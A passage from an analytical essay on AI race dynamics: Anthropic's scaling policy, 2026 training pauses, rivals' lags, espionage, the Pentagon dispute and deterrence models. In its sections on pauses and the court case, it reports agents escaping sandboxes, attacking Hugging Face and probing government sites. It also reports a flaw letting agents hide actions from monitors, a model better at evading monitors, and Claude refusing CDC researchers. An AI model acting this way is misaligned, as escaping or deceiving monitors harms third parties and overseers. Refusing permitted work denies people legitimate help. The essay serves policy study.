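In the first situation, the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under the working test, a model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

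Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the result was ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Some of the later safeguards might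 also be impossible for one company to implement alone. A RAND report describes the security needed to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. An Anthropic insider replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

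The warning makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of deceiving anyone who read the whole policy, but it also means the original pledge was weaker than it sounded. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors refuse to pause, and that is when Anthropic had reserved the right to withdraw. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" when it dropped the pledge, so the pledge was never tested.

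The new wording is arguably closer to the old case for a safety-minded leader, because it tells Anthropic to use a long lead for safety. In a close race, however, it requires a delay only if Anthropic both has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that the risk is contained and hasn't yet matched their protection. If even one of those competitors couldn't show this, Anthropic could follow the appendix without slowing down. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant and whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough.

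### Practices that others copied

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy influenced other companies' written policies more than their pace of development. OpenAI published a broadly similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Some companies also copied the filters that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act.

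This is the best evidence that a careful company can improve its rivals' behaviour, but Anthropic may not deserve all the credit. The British government was asking AI companies to publish safety policies before its international summit in November 2023, so some rivals might have written similar documents anyway.

Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem like a good fit for Anthropic. He also points out that a company can set a good example from second place. If so, Anthropic doesn't need to be first to influence other companies this way.

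The policy appears to have made a practical difference inside Anthropic. The company says it developed better filters to meet its own requirements, and it put its third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025. That month, though, it also changed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that its threat models did not justify it. The change may have been reasonable, but it shows how easily a company can adjust a standard it writes for itself.

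### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began to give up time and sales as well as publishing policies. These are the main cases that they made public in the second half of the year:

| Developer and date | What it held back | What came before it | Length | Over by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some training of its latest models | The July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Yes |
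| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Its models' breaches of three organisations | Several weeks | Probably |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and tool use of its most capable models | A research model's escape onto the internet | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in safety tests | Indefinite | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead |
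| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks | No |

The first of these followed the year's most serious accident. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) also described the pause as partial. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on models it was preparing for release, and gave the dates in *Path to Astra* (2026).

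At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI announced the pause five days later, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* and other reports therefore linked the pause to those sites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* adds that OpenAI expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

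OpenAI used its 11-day pause in training to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents discovered previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training. In a separate review, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

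The short pause gave OpenAI time to find holes that a model might otherwise have used during the next training run, but it was too short for researchers to solve the harder problem of making models that don't look for holes.

OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse in safety tests, according to the Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Withholding a finished flagship was probably OpenAI's most expensive single act of restraint. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only about a month after the planned date. Its testers found that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, so the delay didn't produce a model that was safer in every respect.

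### A delay without an accident

Most of these pauses followed a failure by the company that paused. They suggest that safety-minded developers will pause to fix problems, but many careless companies would also pause after their software attacked someone. Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it.

He announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment first, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The company also suspended the general release of new frontier models, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

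Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between a ninth and a quarter of a 6- to 12-month lead over China. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. *OpenAI and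 Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted these projects would make up for some of the delay.

Progress has also sped up. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a company that lost six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks. Even with the delay, Anthropic is moving much faster than it was in 2025.

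In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project calls the essay a step in the right direction, but thinks developers would need many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. Six weeks hardly matters to someone who shares that view, but it looks more useful to someone who thinks the main danger is a stolen model, since better security could reduce that risk by January.

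Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. An index provider was adding the stock at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay.

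The same post gives good evidence that the delay is real. In a legal filing on 26 October, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft. It listed this among the risks to the business, and a false statement in such a document can have legal consequences.

Anthropic's largest sacrifice for safety may have come earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, this is the clearest case so far of a safety-minded developer giving up a real lead for the sake of caution. The delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so the written policy was a poor guide to what the company would do. However, a developer can still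 use a model for research while keeping it off the market, so the delay may have reduced Anthropic's sales more than its progress.

### Whether rivals slowed down too

No company's pause seems to have led its rivals to pause at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's announcement. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in the month when Anthropic should have started pretraining. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

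Release dates are an imperfect guide, because companies finish most of the training well before they release a model. Google could have slowed its research in November without outsiders noticing. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the late summer, but each had its own accident to deal with, so neither was clearly following the other. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for limits on superintelligence. It called for common action but did not commit OpenAI to a pause.

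In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a leader slows down if it expects its rival to do the same once they are level. Anthropic slowed down without any visible assurance that a rival would do so. This counts in favour of the argument that a safety-minded company would behave differently from one that cares only about profit. But it is one decision lasting a few weeks, and the company can reverse it at any time.

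### Did safety advocates start the race they feared?

Landau-Taylor thinks the people who warned about AGI have done more than anyone to bring it closer. He argues that over two decades they spread the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful, which led ambitious people to try to build it. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had already accused them of accelerating the technology they feared.

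People concerned about AI safety helped found and fund leading AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, one of the most important donors to AI safety, was an early investor in DeepMind, as was Peter Thiel. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Months later, they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of safety work, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Leaders of AI companies recruited at conferences for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can. Anthropic's founders cited ideas about AI alignment when they left OpenAI to start a rival.

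A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a LessWrong discussion of the court emails, says that Musk and Altman had both read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and met him by the end of 2015.

Landau-Taylor also recalls asking two leading advocates in 2013, one of them the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), why publicity would help when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He says both knew the "arms race" argument and accepted that it was entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. He now thinks the argument's only flaw was that it was too grandiose. He and others had imagined a contest with foreign governments, like the space race, but the race turned out to be among American companies competing for profit.

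This is only his memory of the conversation, but the emails support his wider claim that fear of a bad AGI can be a reason to build one. Altman and Musk believed the warnings and concluded that someone better than Google should win. The scientists who joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb had reasoned in much the same way.

Landau-Taylor expects the same thing to happen with governments. He argues that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is too powerful to leave to companies, it will fund military research instead of halting the work. Marcus similarly complains in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings led the government to try to seize the technology.

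Replies to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* have mostly not discussed the history. Commenters on LessWrong's repost objected mainly to the essay's claim that nobody can forecast when AGI will arrive. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy agreed with some of the essay's criticism but defended slowing down. The reader argued that if AI is dangerous, there will probably be accidents that do damage without killing everyone, and slower progress would give people more time to learn from them. The events of 2026 fit this argument fairly well, since OpenAI found and repaired weaknesses in its systems after its agents escaped.

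The best answer to the historical charge is that others would have built the technology anyway. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had not entered AI in response to warnings about superintelligence. Large companies also saw AI's value without needing a philosopher to point it out, and they were spending heavily on it before OpenAI had achieved anything. In February 2016, Brockman reported that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year and that Apple was offering people $550,000.

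This answer is more convincing for AI in general than for the race to AGI. Facebook and Apple wanted better products, and most of their researchers weren't trying to build a general intelligence. DeepMind and OpenAI made AGI their stated goal when few other well-funded laboratories did. A team at OpenAI, including Anthropic's future founders, then bet on making language models much larger when many researchers doubted it would work. If safety advocates sped up the race, they probably did so by providing early money, making AGI an explicit goal and betting on larger models.

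Safety-minded developers may also have made the people leading the race more careful. Without them, a different company might have reached the same capabilities in 2028 with no scaling policies or outside evaluators, and without considering a pause. Amodei argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI.

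Nobody can check this, because we can't observe what would have happened if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed. We don't know how long Google would have kept its chatbot private, or when another company would have trained a model as large as GPT-3. We also don't know how a less safety-minded leader would have responded if its agents had attacked Hugging Face, or whether it would have had such agents by 2026.

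The three companies' actions are some evidence of how a careful leader behaves. They are much weaker evidence of the chance that others would have raced anyway and the risk if those others had won, which also affect whether joining the race was worthwhile. If the three companies together brought AGI forward by just one year, Anthropic's six-week delay would win back about a ninth of that time, and only if its rivals waited too. If the three companies did not bring AGI forward at all, every week of delay is a gain.

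## Whether a leading developer could keep its lead and its independence

A careful company's delay helps only if the company is still ahead afterwards and still makes its own decisions. During the delay, competitors may catch up, spies may steal its work, its own government may overrule it, and a foreign government may attack it.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it estimated that, since January, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

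How far open-weight models lag depends on the skill. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The gap was about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Public tests may also make the followers look closer to the leader than they are, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the four-month gap is closer to eight months. The post also mentions that private tests may overstate the gap, because people often run them on Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a worse version of the model than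 its developer would.

All these figures are backward-looking. On 17 June, for example, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60, as yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The 3.4-month figure doesn't show how long Zhipu would need to reach 60.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the gap between open and closed models differs somewhat from the gap between China and the United States. Epoch estimated the latter separately in January 2026, finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That is close to 80,000 Hours' estimate of six months and within Amodei's range of 6 to 12. The leading American companies are closer to one another.

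The table shows how much of a lead would remain after a pause if the followers kept going at full speed. The pauses are Anthropic's current delay, the longest wait that Amodei wants the law to require before a company uses a new model in its own research, and the pause that Aschenbrenner thinks an intelligence explosion might call for.

| Lead before the pause | After six weeks | After 90 days | After six months |
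|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (a close American rival) | 1.6 months | None | 3 months behind |
| 4 months (open-weight models) | 2.6 months | 1 month | 2 months behind |
| 7 months (Chinese models) | 5.6 months | 4 months | 1 month |

A leader could slow down instead of stopping. At 80% of its rival's speed, a four-month lead would run out after 20 months. But the leader would gain only four months of extra time, the same as if it had stopped until its rival caught up. In Gan's model, the pace that was best for all three labs took 51 months longer than racing, and no developer has a lead close to that long.

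The true leads may be longer, because these estimates compare only publicly available models. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, so nobody outside the company could include it in a comparison. A private model that speeds up research also gives its owner a head start on the next one.

### How rivals copy a leader's work

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it, provided they have enough chips. The leader immediately loses its advantage in that model. The leader still knows how to build the next model and the thief may not, though a stolen model that is good at AI research could help the thief find out.

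In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked them on the message board 4chan. Meta had meant many people to have the model, so the leak did it little harm. A company that lost the weights of an unreleased frontier model would be harmed much more. According to the RAND report Anthropic relies on, nobody yet knows how to stop the most capable governments from stealing weights.

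Methods are valuable too. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers while setting up a company in China. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details about its technology from employees' discussions, though not from the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Neither thief got a finished model, but what they took could save a competitor months of trial and error.

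A competitor can also learn from a model by using it. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic has a reason to publicise such cases because it campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China. It also doesn't know how much the answers improved its competitors' models.

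Rivals can sometimes catch up just by seeing that a method works. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, but DeepSeek also published a training method of its own.

A cautious leader can protect its lead from distillation by keeping its best model private, since competitors can't train on answers they never see. Keeping the model private doesn't prevent espionage.

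### How a government can control a developer

Governments are among the largest potential customers for AI, so they can demand changes to a product before buying it. They can also regulate its maker, or refuse the maker the permits and export licences it needs. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fulfil them ahead of other work.

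A complete government takeover would be harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. No court has decided whether the government would have more power over AGI as a military technology.

The U.S. government is at least paying closer attention to AI. In October 2026, Gizmodo reported that Trump had named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment puts an intelligence chief in charge of a subject that most officials had treated as a business matter, though it gives the government no new legal power over a company's research.

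By then, one developer had already found out what could happen if it refused the government's terms.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

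In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

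Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work as a danger to national security, or consider treating it as essential and using the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

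Amodei refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that time. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. If he had enforced this literally, Anthropic could have lost Amazon and Google, which both work for the military and supply much of the computing power it needs to train Claude. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied only to customers who used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

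OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that its safeguards were "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the military from getting a frontier model, because OpenAI supplied one instead.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws, and it won in one and lost in the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising the government. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no sign that Anthropic was one. She cited an email that a Pentagon official sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, which said "we are very close here". By April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

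On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this second law covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile. The majority said that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivering it. It also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

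The appeals court relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The request was still pending in late November, and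 until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts.

The government has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Many people who distrust Hegseth would still rather have elected officials than a company's executives decide how an army fights. Judge Lin also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

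However, the appeals court's reasoning could make it riskier to build a cautious model. Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and the government can now treat the possibility of refusal as a reason to exclude the model's maker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the decision could enable the government to act more aggressively against contractors it dislikes. A company that depended on military contracts more than Anthropic does might have given in.

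Anthropic kept its two limits, its research programme and its place at the front of the field. Its technical lead probably helped, because agencies still wanted Mythos after the president had told them to stop using its products. But the dispute was about what the military could do with a finished model, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. If officials thought China was weeks from AGI, they might care much more about an American company that wanted to pause for six months.

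### The threat of sabotage

A leader that keeps its own government's support may still face opposition from a foreign government. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for a decisive advantage, rival great powers would sabotage its AI project. In their account, no state would try, because each would expect sabotage. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

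A state might start covertly, by spying on a laboratory and then recruiting an insider or hacking the laboratory's computers to spoil a training run. If that failed, it could attack power stations or bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can already do most of this, so they see MAIM as a description of the present situation. To make that situation more stable, they recommend that governments agree on which actions would bring which responses, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection of each other's projects.

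If this worked, nobody could use a long lead to dominate the world. A careful state could also slow down more safely, because it could threaten to sabotage a rival that tried to overtake it. A company can't make such a threat, so it would need its government to support the slowdown.

Nuclear deterrence has the advantage over MAIM that a government can wait to retaliate until it knows missiles have hit its cities. Under MAIM, it would have to act before its rival finished, perhaps without knowing whether the rival was two months or five years away. An intelligence explosion might take place inside existing data centres, with little for a spy to see. The government might start a war over a false alarm, or it could wait for certainty and act too late.

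Sabotage may also only delay a developer. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and move its work to other computers. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so a threat to do it may not be believable.

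Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, examines how a leader could discourage such attacks in Perry World House's collection. It could protect and hide its laboratories, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by being open and sharing the technology. Threats of retaliation are least convincing against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. Hiding a project makes it harder to reassure others about it. If Fearon is right that AGI would not defeat nuclear deterrence, rivals may have less reason to attack than MAIM supposes. But Mueller points out that their decisions will depend on what they believe AGI can do.

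### Why a state might rush towards a shared disaster

The economist David Tan disputes the idea that a sufficiently terrible risk would make every state stop racing. His model, first circulated in December 2025, appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026). Two players are already racing to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster ruins both, whoever causes it.

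A simplified version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose deploying AGI costs 1 and has a 30% chance of causing disaster. If there is no disaster, the first player to deploy gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each player expects that if it waits, its rival will deploy with the same risk.

| Cost of a disaster to each player | Deploy first | Wait while the rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
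| 100 | −24 | −30 |
| 1,000 | −294 | −300 |

Deploying first is better by 6 in both rows. The disaster is just as likely if the player waits, so its harm cancels out of the comparison. Yet if neither deployed, both would score 0. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect a net loss. A worse disaster makes the region larger, because deploying then does more harm than good in more cases, and the players still do it. He also expects that smaller accidents would not stop the race, since they would leave the winner's prize intact.

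Tan proposes two remedies. One is a penalty that falls only on whoever causes a disaster, so that the loss from the disaster no longer cancels out. In the example, a penalty of more than 20 would make waiting better. Nobody could collect it after human extinction, but he argues that it could still deter a developer who doesn't know whether a failure would be fatal or merely very expensive. The other remedy is to share the prize. Waiting would also be better if the loser received more than about 4.3 of the 10.

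The result depends on the assumption that the rival is certain to deploy. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide whether to race at all and mutual restraint can be stable if the danger is greater than the advantage of being first. Their model is closer to the situation of a government that thinks its rival might still stop, while Tan's applies to one that has given up hope of that.

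### Whether a rival would care who leads

The example's other important assumption is that both players' AIs are equally dangerous. A safety-minded leader's AI is supposed to be less dangerous, and in that case the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out.

Suppose the leader's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the rival's has a 30% chance, and a disaster would lower each developer's score by 100. The rival's expected score is −10 if it waits and −24 if it rushes to deploy first. So a rival that cares only about its own interests should let the careful leader win, and a worse disaster would give it a stronger reason to do so.

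But this works only if the rival believes that the leader is more careful. If it thinks the risks are equal, the first row of the table applies and it deploys. It must also find the leader's victory tolerable. Suppose it counts domination by the leader as a loss of 20. Waiting then scores −28, which is worse than −24, so the rival deploys even though it knows that its own AI is three times as dangerous. In this example, it switches from waiting to deploying when the loss from domination reaches about 16.

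Anthropic's limits on military use would do little to reassure Beijing on that point. The limit on surveillance protects Americans, and the contracts allowed Claude to help with foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. The day before Trump's ban, Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) about the importance of using AI "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". Chinese officials might accept that Anthropic is careful about accidents and still expect its success to leave China at America's mercy.

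They would also have to ask who would control the AI once it existed. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms, and OpenAI was ready to take Anthropic's place. A foreign government would therefore be unwise to rely on the intentions of any American company's founders, and would want to know what the US government had promised and how to verify it.

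## Whether rivals can slow down together

No American company can make promises to Beijing on behalf of its competitors or its government. A careful leader might therefore do more good by persuading its rivals to accept a common rule than by slowing down alone. In Gan's model of competing labs, one lab's restraint reduced the risk much less than a common rule did.

### What competitors agreed to in 2026

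AI workers, executives and governments made several attempts at joint restraint in the second half of 2026:

| Date | Attempt | Whom it binds | What it asks of them | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | US support for developing the tools a slowdown would need | None |
| 12 September | Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | None so far |
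| 25 September | US–China AI dialogue | The two governments | Keep talking, including about AI incidents | None |
| 29 September | White House accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, voluntarily | Four layers of safety controls and audits | None |
| 30 November | Amodei's principles for a law | Nobody, unless Congress acts | Risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators and safety thresholds | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next |

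More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the July letter (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked Washington to back international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In a statement Zvi quotes, OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which a company can agree to without giving anything up.

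Amodei asked for more in September. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in the Indian Express, sets out his plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

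Altman, Amodei's main rival, promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But nobody agreed to a limit on speed, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

The White House accord brought together all the leading American developers and Nvidia, which makes most of their chips. An agreement to limit the speed of development would need much the same members. But the accord has no penalties and leaves each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes.

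The US–China dialogue followed a summit between Trump and Xi. Reuters reported that the two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November, but it is unclear whether they did. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify restraint.

Amodei's November essay contains the only speed limit in the table, a waiting period during which people would study each new model. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would stop AI research from accelerating out of control. A government agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker. Companies would also have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests.

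Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If China stopped too, his first reason would no longer apply, leaving only the other two.

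### Four ways to limit speed

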